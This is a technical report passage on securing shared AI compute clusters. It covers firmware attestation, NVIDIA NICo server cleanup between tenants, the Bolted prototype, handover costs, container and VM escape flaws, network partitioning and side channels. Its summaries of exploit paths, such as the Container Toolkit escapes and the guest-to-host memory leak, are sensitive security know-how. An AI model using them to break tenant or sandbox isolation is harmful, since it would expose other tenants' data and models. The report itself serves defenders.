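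Version 2.1 added key management for self-encrypting drives, including an erase that the hardware can attest to. The attestation would give operators better evidence of erasure than a success message from the drive's firmware.

It is unclear how many data-centre chips contain Caliptra. Bryankel, writing for Microsoft in October 2025, claimed "broad adoption" but named no products. ABI Research, a market analyst, reported that the vendors it examined had not yet announced any product lines and expected progress in 2026. It also noted that NVIDIA supplies its own root of trust for each family of GPUs and DPUs. Axiado advertises a server control chip with Caliptra built in. A manufacturer's membership of the Caliptra project does not show that a given device contains Caliptra, so an operator has to check which root of trust each purchased device uses.

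### Microsoft's Cerberus chip

Microsoft uses Cerberus, a security chip it designed, in its Azure cloud. Microsoft says the chip controls access to firmware on the motherboard and attached devices from before start-up until the server shuts down. *Project Cerberus*, from Microsoft, explains that each platform has a list of authorised firmware versions. Cerberus sends measurements to a central service, which determines whether the server may join the fleet and run customers' workloads.

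Servers also go through this check after repairs and reinstallations. Microsoft says thousands of servers undergo maintenance each day, so the decision has to be automatic. A newer BMC design called Hydra has a built-in root of trust. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes Hydra as part of the control module in Azure's servers.

Microsoft's clearest deployment figure is for the Azure Integrated HSM. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reported that all new Azure servers in 2025 contained this chip. It stores and uses encryption keys but does not check firmware, so the figure does not show how many servers have Cerberus or Hydra.

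### Approved firmware with flaws

Attestation can confirm that a server runs exactly the approved firmware, but that firmware may still have a serious flaw. For example, unmodified BMC firmware with the MegaRAC login flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 would have had a valid signature and the hash its maker intended.

The best response is to keep updating the list of reference values. When a flaw becomes known, the operator removes the affected version from the list, and servers that still run it fail their next attestation. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues consider this an advantage over checking signatures alone, because a tenant can confirm that the provider has kept its firmware up to date. Independent reviews may find some flaws earlier, and Microsoft and Google set up a scheme for such reviews with the Open Compute Project in 2023. These measures don't help against a flaw that only the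 attacker knows about.

### Changes after the measurement

A measurement describes code as it was when it was hashed. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running BMC and changes only its working memory, the stored firmware and the recorded hash stay the same.

Caliptra itself had a similar gap. In August 2026 the project disclosed a flaw in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of its permanent start-up code, recorded in OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (2026). An attacker can change firmware after Caliptra has verified it but before it loads, and attestation still reports the hash of the original. To do this, the attacker must already control the firmware of a companion processor on the same chip and have access to a particular area of unprotected memory.

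The project has corrected its code, but manufacturers cannot rewrite permanent code in a finished chip. They would have to block access to that memory in any chip that already contains the flaw. Bryankel had emphasised that each release goes through peer-reviewed test plans and formal verification by outside firms. These measures reduce the number of such faults, but they missed one in the component that all later checks rely on.

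Bolted checks for later changes by continuing to attest while the server runs, comparing each newly loaded program with the tenant's list of approved programs. This catches a new malicious program, but not necessarily an attack that alters a program already in memory. Between tenants, the operator can cut mains power to clear working memory, then measure everything again. This removes an attacker who changed only memory, but the attacker can return if the flaw they used hasn't been fixed.

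### Parts that nobody measures

In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that GPU attestation still succeeded after they changed the driver code that runs in the host's kernel, even though the attestation report includes "driver" measurements. A reply explained that these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

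The GPU's report was correct, but its label was easy to misread. A malicious driver could still interfere with the data it passes to the GPU. The remedy suggested in the thread is to check the driver when attesting the host.

Even within one component, attestation may cover only part of the start-up record. A TPM has many registers, each for a different kind of software or setting. In December 2025, NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* listed support for only two of these registers on its switches. They cover the core start-up firmware, its drivers and security settings.

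An operator can look for unmeasured firmware by listing every part that has firmware and noting which measurement covers it. The DGX B300's 21-entry firmware table is a starting point. Parts without a measurement, which may include power supplies and small logic chips, need a different safeguard, such as blocking tenants from the parts' update functions or rewriting the firmware from outside.

### Stolen keys

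An attacker who steals a manufacturer's firmware-signing key can make malicious firmware that passes secure boot. Measured boot still exposes the firmware unless the attacker can also add its hash to the list of reference values. Different people should therefore control the signing key and the list.

Microsoft has a permanent ledger of authorised firmware that outsiders can audit. If a verifier accepts only firmware listed in such a ledger, an attacker who has stolen the signing key must publish an entry to get their firmware accepted, and the manufacturer can see a release it did not make. This makes it harder to use a stolen key secretly, though it does not prevent the theft.

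An attacker who steals a device's attestation key can forge the report itself, but only for that device. Theft of a key that certifies devices is worse, because the thief can create identities for devices that do not exist. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates*, the company's factories use multiple certifying keys under a common root, so NVIDIA could stop trusting one stolen key without rejecting every switch it has made.

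### Reports from the wrong machine

A fresh nonce proves that a report is new, but not which machine produced it. A compromised server could forward the verifier's challenge to a clean server of the same model and return that server's answer, in which the signature, nonce and measurements would all be correct.

The verifier can prevent this by recording each device's public key when the operator installs it and accepting an answer only from that device. The clean server's key would not match the record. Someone with physical access might still move the genuine security chip to a different board, which a key check cannot detect.

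Operators may also want to issue their own certificates, but NVIDIA's interface for the BlueField BMC supports only NVIDIA's certificate chain. Google and AMD engineers planned a talk on this problem for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit. According to the abstract, published by CHIPS Alliance (2026), operators and tenants need to add their own identities to devices, and SPDM had lacked basic functions for this.

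### When reference values lag behind updates

A mismatch does not always mean an attack. NVIDIA's update for the switch unit's BMC always includes an FPGA image, and the update's reference file covers the pair. If an operator updates only the BMC, the combination may match no reference file, even though both parts came from NVIDIA. The two NVSwitch chips can also differ briefly during an update, and so can the two flash copies of one component's firmware.

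Frequent false alarms could lead staff to approve mismatches without investigating, which would let a real attack through. The better response is to keep the server out of service, finish the whole update, fully restart the server and attest again. If the mismatch remains, the operator should treat the firmware as altered and rewrite it from outside the device.

The verifier may also be unable to obtain a reference value. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for whether the verifier fetched the reference files and whether the measurements matched. An operator should not admit a GPU when the files are missing. A cluster without internet access needs local copies, as does any operator who wants to continue during an outage, although NVIDIA presents its central service as a way to avoid keeping them. NVIDIA signs the files, so the operator can check that a local copy is genuine. The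 operator also has to keep the copy current, or the verifier could go on approving a version that NVIDIA has since replaced for security reasons.

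## The steps for handing a server to its next user

Erasing drives and checking firmware protect the next tenant only if the operator does both at every handover, in a safe order. In a large cluster, software runs the sequence. The open-source NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo) is a useful example because its documentation lists each step. It manages bare-metal servers and assigns them whole, not GPU by GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Instance and Fabric Issues*.

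According to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, before a tenant arrives, NICo locks the server's start-up settings and turns off the channel between the host and the BMC, which a bare-metal tenant might otherwise use to replace firmware. Tenants cannot reach the BMC over the network either. NVIDIA's *Overview*, from April 2026, describes a separate console service that first checks whether the user currently holds the machine.

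### From release to reuse

NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes what happens when a tenant gives up a server:

1. NICo restarts the server into a discovery image, a small operating system that the server loads over the network. The tenant's own system stops running. A program in the image, called Scout, does most of the cleaning.
2. NICo moves the server back to the administrative network. It removes the tenant's settings from the DPU, reclaims the tenant's network addresses and cuts off the tenant's metadata, the settings that a cloud supplies to a server at start-up.
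3. If the operator has turned on attestation, NICo compares the TPM's measurements with stored reference values.
4. Scout erases the drives. On SSDs that use the common NVMe interface, it runs a format command with the option for cryptographic erase. Where the drive allows it, Scout then replaces the old partitions with a single new one.
5. Scout checks that the memory-overwrite flag is set.
6. Scout resets the cards for InfiniBand, a fast network that links nodes for computation.
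7. NICo forces a restart, which also applies any waiting changes to the start-up settings.
8. NICo compares the firmware with the site's approved versions and the installed parts with the expected inventory.
9. The server returns to the pool, in a state called Ready.

On servers whose management software supports it, NICo also clears the TPM, which removes keys the tenant created there. NVIDIA does not give this step a fixed place in the sequence.

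Some Dell servers need extra steps because they have a separate controller for their boot drives. NICo turns off the BMC's lockdown, wipes the controller, waits for Scout to clean everything else, rebuilds the boot volume and turns the lockdown back on. If the wipe fails, NICo retries it and may cut and restore the server's power.

The steps produce evidence of very different strength, and a failure does not always stop the handover automatically.

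| Step | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery image | Change of state in NICo's records | The server stays at this step, and a counter shows repeated restarts |
| Network | The DPU's report that it has left all tenant networks | NICo does not report the release as complete |
| Attestation, if on | The TPM's signed measurements | NICo withholds a certificate that Scout needs to continue |
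| SSD erasure | Scout's result and message | NICo marks the server as failed and keeps it out of the pool |
| Hard-disk erasure | Scout's result and message | NVIDIA tells the operator to keep the server out of the pool |
| Memory check | The value of the flag | The server does not meet NVIDIA's checklist for reuse |
| InfiniBand reset | Scout's result and a health alert | The alert stops the sequence |
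| TPM clearing | Varies by server model and site | Staff may have to clear it by hand |
| Firmware check | Installed versions | NICo updates the firmware or quarantines the server |
| Inventory check | List of parts found | The server waits at this step |

A server can also pass NVIDIA's checklist after a failed drive erasure if the site has approved an exception. Later versions of NICo have tightened other steps. NVIDIA reports that since version 2.1, a missing GPU raises an alert, and NICo can change the BMC's password while no tenant has the machine.

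### Memory that nobody checks

NVIDIA listed version 2.2 as NICo's current release in October 2026. As of November, NVIDIA's lifecycle page for NICo lists six sanitisation steps for the host, none of which mentions GPU memory. But in *Key Capabilities* (June 2026), NVIDIA promised secure erasure of GPU memory between tenants. Scout's report has fields for SSDs, hard disks, main memory, the overwrite flag and InfiniBand, but none for the GPUs.

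The restarts may clear GPU memory as a side effect, as a reset did on some older cards with error correction on. An operator cannot tell from Scout's report whether they do. NICo's code is public, so the operator can look for the erasure there, and a marker test on one node of each type would show whether the erasure works.

The check for main memory passes when the overwrite flag is set to 1. NICo then forces a restart, so no operating system can cancel the overwrite request. But the check runs before the restart, so it cannot show that the firmware cleared the memory.

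An operator could start the discovery image again and check that the firmware has set the flag back to 0. That would be better evidence, though it still comes from the firmware. Scout's report can also include a separate result for clearing main memory, but NVIDIA marks it "when present" and does not explain how Scout produces it.

### Attestation that accepts anything

NICo leaves attestation off by default, which weakens the evidence from every other step. According to NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, NICo uses attestation to verify that the discovery image does not change between starts. Scout runs inside that image, so without this check, altered start-up firmware could load an altered Scout that reports every drive as clean.

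In *Key Capabilities*, NVIDIA claims that NICo never relies on reports from inside a host for security decisions. The cleanup seems to contradict this, since Scout runs on the host it is cleaning and NICo uses Scout's report to decide whether the host can return to the pool.

Turning on attestation gives less protection than it could, because NICo takes its reference values from delivered machines instead of from the manufacturer. It treats a machine as sound when it first arrives, and uses that machine's measurements as the standard for others with the same maker, model and start-up firmware version. NVIDIA calls this "trust on first use". A server that someone altered before delivery could therefore pass every later check.

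The first measurements may also record a weak configuration. NVIDIA's example log, from a Dell machine, shows both secure boot and protection against direct memory access turned off. If an operator approved those values, the server would pass attestation at each handover with both protections still off.

An operator can also run attestation in a permissive mode, in which NICo approves new measurements automatically. NVIDIA's sample rule covers every machine on a site and saves only four of the 12 registers in its example. Two of those four contain only a marker between stages of start-up. NVIDIA describes this as an "accept anything" setting and advises caution. The setting is tempting because measurements change often, and on a new site every machine fails until someone approves a set of values.

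### Firmware outside the check

NVIDIA advises cloud operators to check at each turnover that all firmware on all devices is in a known good state. NICo covers only some of that firmware, namely the start-up and BMC firmware in its baseline for hosts and several kinds of firmware on the DPU. NICo collects its hardware inventory through the BMC, so malicious BMC firmware could report a false version number.

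NVIDIA states that measured boot is unsuitable for monitoring firmware other than the host's start-up firmware, and that it does not work on DPUs because they have no TPM. BlueField DPUs can produce signed measurements through their own BMC, but an operator would have to set up that check separately.

The network step has a similar weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Managed Host State Diagrams*, NICo relies on the settings and health that the DPU's software reports and does not independently verify where the hardware sends traffic. This should catch a slow or misconfigured DPU, but a DPU with a bootkit could report that it had left a tenant's network when it had not. Testing whether another machine can still reach the released server at its old addresses would not depend on the DPU's report.

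### Shortcuts and site policy

Staff can also bypass the whole sequence. When NICo's record of a server becomes stuck, an administrator can force its deletion and let NICo discover the server again. NVIDIA's *Force deleting and rebuilding NICo hosts* warns that this skips all cleanup and that the tenant's operating system may still be running. The rebuild instructions consist of restarts and rediscovery, with no erasure. After a forced deletion, an operator should therefore run the normal cleanup before anyone else gets the server.

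A tenant can also skip the release sequence by reinstalling the operating system on a server it already holds, which is faster than releasing the server and requesting it again. A laboratory that counts as one tenant could pass a server between teams this way, and the new team would get a server that had gone through neither the full drive erasure nor the firmware checks.

NVIDIA lists two of the strongest measures, fully removing mains power and reinstalling the firmware, as manual procedures for use only when a site's policy requires them. Two operators running the same version of NICo can therefore give their tenants quite different protection. IBM promised in 2019 to reinstall BMC firmware at every change of customer, which is stricter than NICo's default. NVIDIA asks staff to record each manual procedure, the machine, the reason, the person responsible and the evidence for returning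 the server to the pool. A tenant who wants to know what happened to a server could ask for that record.

### Bolted

NICo's tenants rely on the operator to choose the settings and run the checks. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues designed Bolted, a 2019 prototype, to leave the provider as little to do as possible. The provider has to run only an isolation service, about 3,000 lines of code, which assigns servers and connects them to networks. A tenant can run the other services itself, including one that supplies the operating system and another that compares the server's measurements with the tenant's own list and releases encryption keys only if they match.

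A server joins a tenant's group as follows:

1. The tenant reserves a server, and the isolation service moves it to an "airlock", a private network where other servers awaiting a check cannot infect it.
2. The server starts LinuxBoot, a small open-source replacement for most of the usual start-up firmware, and a program that reports its measurements.
3. The attestation service checks the report. The provider has published each server's TPM key, so the tenant can confirm that the answer comes from the server it reserved.
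4. If the check succeeds, the server joins the tenant's network, receives its keys and starts the tenant's operating system. If the check fails, the server goes to a "rejected pool", cut off from the rest of the cloud.

Bolted avoids having to erase drives by storing nothing on them. Each server uses a disk image on the network and fetches only the parts it needs, typically less than 1 per cent of the image. This works well for an operating system, but a server has to load a model's weights in full. Loading a 2 TB model would take about 27 minutes over the prototype's 10-gigabit network. A tenant who needs the local drives can encrypt them with a key that exists only in memory.

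Main memory gets a stronger guarantee than in NICo. LinuxBoot overwrites the memory each time the server starts, before it hands control to an operating system. The server must restart before another tenant can take it over, so a tenant who has verified LinuxBoot at the start of a lease knows that it will clear the memory at the end. The guarantee fails if the provider replaces the firmware through the BMC during the lease, but the researchers assume the provider cannot do this.

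Tenants can choose how much of this process they want. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues describe three example tenants: a student who wants speed, a professor who distrusts other tenants, and a security-sensitive customer who also wants to rely on the provider as little as possible.

| Tenant | Checks and encryption | Time to prepare a server |
|---|---|---|
| Student | None | Under 3 minutes with LinuxBoot |
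| Professor | The provider's attestation service | Under 4 minutes with LinuxBoot |
| Security-sensitive customer | The tenant's own attestation service; encrypted disk and network | About 7 minutes with ordinary start-up firmware |

Foreman, a widely used installation tool that made no security checks, took about 11 minutes, 1.6 times as long as the slowest of these. Much of Bolted's advantage came from LinuxBoot, which completed its start-up tests in 40 seconds, while the ordinary firmware took about four minutes. Bolted also didn't have to copy a full operating system to the local drive and then restart.

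Protecting a server from an untrusted provider slows the user's work more once the server is running than during setup. In Bolted's tests, encrypting the disk had little effect, but encrypting network traffic nearly halved its speed. On 16 servers, a calculation with little communication slowed by about 18 per cent, while one that communicates constantly took about three times as long. Sorting 260 GB of data slowed by about 30 per cent. The tests already used the processors' built-in encryption circuits. Training a large model across many nodes also needs constant communication, so encryption like Bolted's would probably slow it badly too.

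The security-sensitive tenant can also keep checking the server during the lease. In a test, the attestation service detected an unapproved program in under a second, and the other servers had cut off the affected server after about three seconds.

The published tests of Bolted did not include an AI server. They used ordinary Dell machines, and the 16 servers in the cluster had only software-emulated TPMs. Preparation times stayed fairly flat up to eight servers at once but rose sharply at 16, partly because the prototype had a single airlock and checked one server at a time. The checks did not cover the firmware of BMCs, drives, network cards or GPUs, so Bolted would have missed the altered BMC firmware in Cloudborne.

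### What cloud providers publish

A customer who rents servers usually has only the provider's account of what happens between tenants. Lambda, which rents out GPU servers, says that the DPU on its bare-metal machines runs in a mode that the host's operating system cannot tamper with, and that customers have direct access to the TPM, so they can attest the server themselves. Lambda offers these machines first in clusters that it physically isolates for a single customer. Its announcement does not mention how it erases drives, GPU memory or firmware before another customer gets the hardware.

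IBM is more specific about cleaning. It made commitments after Cloudborne and has also published a policy for erasing local drives. But Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues point out that customers of such clouds cannot verify the firmware themselves. IBM's commitments describe the cleaning, and TPM access like Lambda's would complement them by letting customers check part of the result.

Google Cloud publishes erasure instructions for its Distributed Cloud appliance, a self-contained unit for use outside Google's data centres. The steps include installing firmware on the HPE server's BMC and resetting the network switch to its factory settings. The instructions do not show what Google does with servers in its public cloud.

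### Quarantine and dedicated pools

Quarantine means keeping a suspect server out of the pool and disconnected from everything except the tools needed to examine it. NICo quarantines servers that it cannot bring to the approved firmware version. According to NVIDIA, when a tenant returns a server because of a fault, NICo runs its normal cleanup and then attaches a health flag to the machine. That order is fine for a broken fan, but after a suspected attack the cleanup would destroy evidence on the drives. The operator should therefore preserve the drives, with the tenant's agreement, before the cleanup starts.

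A quarantined server may still hold the previous tenant's data, because NICo attests a server before erasing its drives. If the attestation fails, the data stays on the drives while Scout repeats its request once a minute for up to ten years. Staff should guard such a server as they would a drive full of model weights, and should not send it away for repair.

An operator can reduce the risk of a failed cleanup by reserving a pool of servers for sensitive work. Leftover data is most harmful when a server moves from sensitive work to less trusted users, and planted code when it moves the other way. If a laboratory trains its newest models in one pool and evaluates untrusted agents in another, neither move happens. The servers still need cleaning between workloads in the same pool, but a mistake exposes data to people with similar access.

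A server that has to change pools needs a more thorough procedure. NICo's steps for removing a server from a site are a reasonable starting point. According to NVIDIA, these steps reset the host's start-up settings and install a standard software image on every DPU. Neither appears in the list of routine steps between tenants. The operator would also have to reinstall the BMC's firmware and disconnect the server from mains power.

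### What a handover costs

A server earns nothing while the operator cleans it. The daily cost for one node is

cleanup minutes ÷ 60 × price per hour × turnovers per day.

NVIDIA states that deleting and recreating a NICo instance can take more than 90 minutes. The table uses 90 minutes and an assumed price of $40 an hour for an eight-GPU node. It also shows a four-minute handover, close to Bolted's time with the provider's attestation. Four minutes is optimistic for an AI server, which has far more memory and more parts to start. In both cases, the next workload begins as soon as the server is ready.

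| | Two-hour evaluation | 30-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| Turnovers per day, 90-minute handover | 6.9 | 0.03 |
| Daily cost, 90-minute handover | $411 | $2 |
| Share of the node's time | 43% | 0.2% |
| Daily cost, 4-minute handover | $31 | $0.09 |
| Share of the node's time | 3.2% | 0.01% |

Even slow manual work adds little to the cost of the training run. A 90-minute handover of 1,000 nodes would lose $60,000 of computing time, compared with $28.8 million for the run itself. Another half-hour to disconnect the mains and reinstall firmware would raise the share of lost time from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, and the technician's wages would be extra. Cost is therefore a weak argument against the full procedure after a long run, which is also when the drives are most likely to contain valuable weights.

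For short evaluations, a 90-minute handover takes almost as long as the work itself. A dedicated pool does not remove this delay and can add idle time. A spare node left idle for a day costs $960, as much as 16 such handovers.

Grouping evaluations under one lease helps more. If a team runs ten two-hour evaluations in a row before releasing the server, the share of time lost falls from 43 to 7 per cent. However, each evaluation can still read or alter what earlier ones in the group left on the server, so an evaluation of an untrusted agent should have its own lease.

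## Separating workloads that run at the same time

Cleaning a server between tenants protects those who use it one after another, but tenants who use it at the same time need a boundary that holds while they are working. With every such boundary, the tenants still share something, even if it is only a network or the software that manages the cluster, and an attacker can try to use what is shared to reach another tenant.

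### From a shared GPU to a separate rack

The table runs roughly from the weakest boundary to the strongest.

| Boundary | What each workload has to itself | What neighbours still share |
|---|---|---|
| Processes taking turns on a GPU | A share of the time | The GPU, its driver and the operating system |
| Containers | Files and a private view of the system | The operating-system kernel, the GPU driver and the tool that connects containers to GPUs |
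| MIG partitions | Compute units, cache and GPU memory | The GPU driver, and the GPU's power supply and link to the host |
| Virtual machines with whole GPUs | An operating system, a GPU driver and GPUs | The hypervisor, the CPUs, main memory, and NVLink unless the operator partitions it |
| Whole nodes | A server | Cluster networks, storage and, in some racks, NVLink |
| Whole racks | The rack's servers and NVLink | Cluster networks, storage and management software |

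The order is only rough, because containers separate software while MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) separates hardware. An operator can give a container its own MIG partition, which keeps other workloads off its part of the GPU. But a program that breaks out of a container reaches the host, which controls every partition.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs on one GPU at the same time. Wang and Oswald consider it unsuitable for multiple tenants because it separates the programs' memory addresses less completely than true GPU virtualisation does. NVIDIA's vGPU software, which divides a GPU between virtual machines, gives each machine separate memory addresses.

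MIG's main weakness is the driver that all partitions depend on. Red Hat notes that SR-IOV, the partitioning method on AMD's Instinct GPUs, separates drivers more completely but with more overhead. Changing the partitions also carries risk. Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, describes a 2026 flaw (CVE-2026-24197) that lets a local user corrupt data or hang the GPU during the change, but it does not mention a data leak. Operators can lower the risk by changing partitions only when no workloads are running on the GPU.

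NVIDIA's MIG can split a GPU into up to seven partitions. If all seven are equal, each gets an eighth of the memory, which is at most 36 GB on a B300. That is enough for a model with 15 billion parameters at two bytes each. A trillion-parameter model needs several whole GPUs, so MIG cannot separate it from other workloads. The lower three boundaries in the table are therefore the ones that matter for the most valuable weights.

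Giving each tenant a whole rack can be expensive. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs over NVLink. If a job needs eight of them and the other 64 stay idle, the idle GPUs waste $320 an hour, at the price assumed earlier of $40 an hour for eight GPUs. A training run on thousands of GPUs fills whole racks anyway, so separating it this way adds almost no cost.

### Container escapes through NVIDIA's toolkit

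A container cannot normally use a GPU, because the GPU's driver belongs to the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides access. When a container starts, the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and places the necessary files and devices inside the container. It uses those privileges while handling files that the tenant supplied, before all of the container's restrictions are in force.

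In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The toolkit checked files in the container before using them, and a hostile container could change the files in between. The container could then read every file on the host, and could reach the service that starts containers and use it to run commands as the host's administrator. Wiz estimated that over 35 per cent of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. The figure does not measure successful attacks.

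The danger was greatest at companies that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. Wiz first asked whether a shared GPU might leak one customer's models or prompts to another, but set that question aside when it found that the toolkit was easier to attack.

Many operators run containers with Kubernetes, which assigns them to nodes in a cluster. Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and in some cases an attacker could take over an entire cluster shared by several tenants. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google tool that puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, although Wiz's method of taking over the host did not always work there without changes.

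NVIDIA's first fix, released 25 days after Wiz's report, was incomplete, and a second followed in version 1.17.4 of the toolkit. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described another escape, CVE-2025-23266. A helper program on the host accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files a container starts from. A hostile image could use those settings to run code as the host's administrator. According to Wiz, the attacker could then steal or alter the models of every other customer on the machine.

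A year later, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a successor in *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), published on 1 July. It involves the same type of mistake as in 2024, a gap between checking something and using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates the attack as difficult but lists low privileges as enough to attempt it. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards, so operators have to update.

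| Flaw | Public since | Severity | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Critical | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359, a way around that fix | February 2025 | High | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

Operators who installed toolkit version 1.17.4 but no later update were protected from only the first two flaws. Having containers request GPUs through a newer method, the Container Device Interface, also gave only partial protection. It avoided the 2024 flaw, but toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were still vulnerable to the 2025 flaw when using it.

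Wiz recommends never relying on containers as the only barrier between tenants, and adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security products, but the toolkit's record supports its advice. If each tenant's containers run inside that tenant's own virtual machine, code that escapes a container can reach only that tenant's work. The same arrangement suits a laboratory that evaluates untrusted AI agents, with one virtual machine per evaluation.

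### Escapes from virtual machines

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier, but it still depends on software in the host. In October, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw in the host's Linux networking code. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found that a program inside a virtual machine could send malformed network packets and receive pieces of the host's memory in return.

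Yibelo demonstrated the leak on live servers at Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine. Each packet returned about 32 bytes. Reading the 2 TB of main memory in a DGX B300 would therefore take at least 62.5 billion packets, or more than 17 hours at a million packets per second, which makes the leak a slow way to steal a large model. An encryption key can fit in a single packet, though the attacker may have to collect many packets before one contains a key.

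On his own machines, which copied Vercel's set-up, Yibelo also crashed the host and took control of it. Control of the host would give an attacker access to a model much faster than the leak would. Vercel found no sign that anyone in its security challenge had read customers' data, and The Hacker News reports no attacks elsewhere.

The Hacker News does not report a test on a GPU server. On such a server, packets may bypass the faulty code if each virtual machine has direct use of part of a network card. If the host's kernel forwards the packets instead, the server could have the same problem as Vercel's. The fix adds a check at five places in the kernel, and its author describes it as an additional layer of defence rather than a full check of incoming packets.

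Dividing one GPU between virtual machines adds another program that can fail, the vGPU manager, which runs on the host and handles requests from every tenant. A 2025 flaw let a malicious virtual machine overflow part of the manager's memory and possibly run code there (GCVE, 2025). Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed another 114 flaws in its drivers and vGPU software on 30 September 2026. Sixteen were in the vGPU software, and the worst, in the Linux vGPU manager, has a severity of 9.9 out of 10, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

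Many of these flaws may be hard to exploit across tenants, but their number is still a reason to give each virtual machine whole GPUs, because the operator can then leave out the vGPU manager. The driver runs inside the tenant's own virtual machine, so a flaw in it mainly endangers that tenant.

### Separation on the networks

Two tenants on separate servers can still reach each other over the cluster's networks. An operator could give each tenant separate switches and cables, but dividing one physical network in software is cheaper. According to NVIDIA, its NICo controller does this with a different mechanism for each network.

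On the ordinary Ethernet network, each server's DPU builds a virtual network called an overlay. A common format for this is VXLAN, and it works as follows:

1. The tenant's server sends a normal packet.
2. The DPU wraps it in a second packet and adds the number of the tenant's virtual network. The number has 24 bits, which allows about 16.8 million networks.
3. The switches deliver the outer packet without looking inside.
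4. The DPU at the other end removes the wrapping and passes the packet on only if its own server belongs to that network.

Each DPU uses a companion protocol, EVPN, to find the other members of the network. The tenant's operating system never handles the network number, so a tenant with administrator access to the server cannot change it to join another network unless they also take over the DPU.

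InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys. Each key has 16 bits, of which 15 identify the partition and one marks the port as a full or limited member. Two ports can communicate only if they have the same partition number and at least one is a full member. If a storage server is a full member and the tenants are limited members, each tenant can reach the storage but not the other tenants. The receiving network card checks the key. Switches can check it too, which gives some protection against a card with altered firmware.

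Despite its name, a partition key is not secret, and neither it nor a VXLAN number encrypts anything. Someone who can copy traffic inside a switch can read it unless the tenants encrypt it themselves, and the Bolted tests showed how much that encryption can reduce speed.

NVLink needs a third mechanism because GPUs use it to read and write each other's memory directly. In a rack such as the GB200 NVL72, management software called NMX-M divides the GPUs into partitions, and a GPU can reach only the others in its own partition. NICo will not assign a server until the rack's NVLink connections are complete and healthy. This check shows that the links work, but not that the partitions are isolated from each other. An operator can test the isolation by confirming that an attempt to access a GPU in another partition fails.

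The job scheduler also needs information about the partitions. Red Hat gives the example of a server with GPUs 0 to 3 in one group and 4 to 7 in another. Without that information, the scheduler might assign GPUs 1 and 5 to the same job. Red Hat's main concern is that the two would communicate slowly. But if other tenants are using the remaining GPUs, the job would also have NVLink access to other tenants' GPUs in both groups.

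### Who controls the partitions

Tenants should not be able to reach the control plane, the software that sets these boundaries, because anyone who controls it can change the boundaries without having to break through them.

| Boundary | What sets it | What an attacker in control could do |
|---|---|---|
| Containers in a cluster | Kubernetes control plane | Start programs on any node and read stored passwords |
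| Ethernet overlays | NICo, through a program on each DPU | Add a server to another tenant's network |
| InfiniBand partitions | NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) | Give a port another tenant's key |
| NVLink partitions | NMX-M | Put GPUs of two tenants in one partition |

At a site that uses NICo for all its networks, the last three boundaries share a point of failure, because NICo also sends the instructions to UFM and NMX-M. It manages the BMC passwords too, so an intruder who compromised NICo might go on to replace firmware.

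In September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (NICo). Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) lists the worst as a login built into the software, with a severity of 9.8. Another left an important function with no login. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 2.0. If a site still runs version 1.9 or earlier, an attacker on the management network may be able to rewrite its partitions, however well designed they are.

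NVIDIA also had to fix the layers around NICo that summer. In August, *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) reported multiple flaws in UFM, which assigns the InfiniBand keys. *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (AhnLab, 2026) covers flaws in NVIDIA's switch operating systems. One flaw, in Cumulus Linux, could let an attacker run code by sending a malformed version of the messages that devices use to identify themselves to their neighbours. NICo's DPUs also run a form of Cumulus, so operators should check whether they need the update too.

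These reports show that the control plane needs the same isolation as the tenants' data, although none of them describes an attack on an AI cluster. NVIDIA recommends a separate Kubernetes control plane for each tenant, though several can run as virtual machines on one physical server. This way, a tenant who takes over a control plane gains only the nodes already assigned to it. NICo, UFM and NMX-M serve the whole site, and the operator can protect them only by limiting who can connect and installing updates quickly.

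### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through timing, contention, power or another by-product of computation, even if access controls work correctly. For example, two workloads that share a cache can evict each other's data. An attacker that times its own memory accesses will find some of them slower after the other workload has used the cache.

Such timings reveal a model's structure more readily than its weights. A layer's running time depends on its size, so the pattern of busy and quiet periods may show the number of layers and their rough sizes. It can also show the length of a prompt or an answer. But a standard matrix multiplication takes about the same time whatever numbers it multiplies, so its timing reveals little about individual weights. Even if a channel did reveal weights at 1 MB per second, copying 2 TB would take 23 days.

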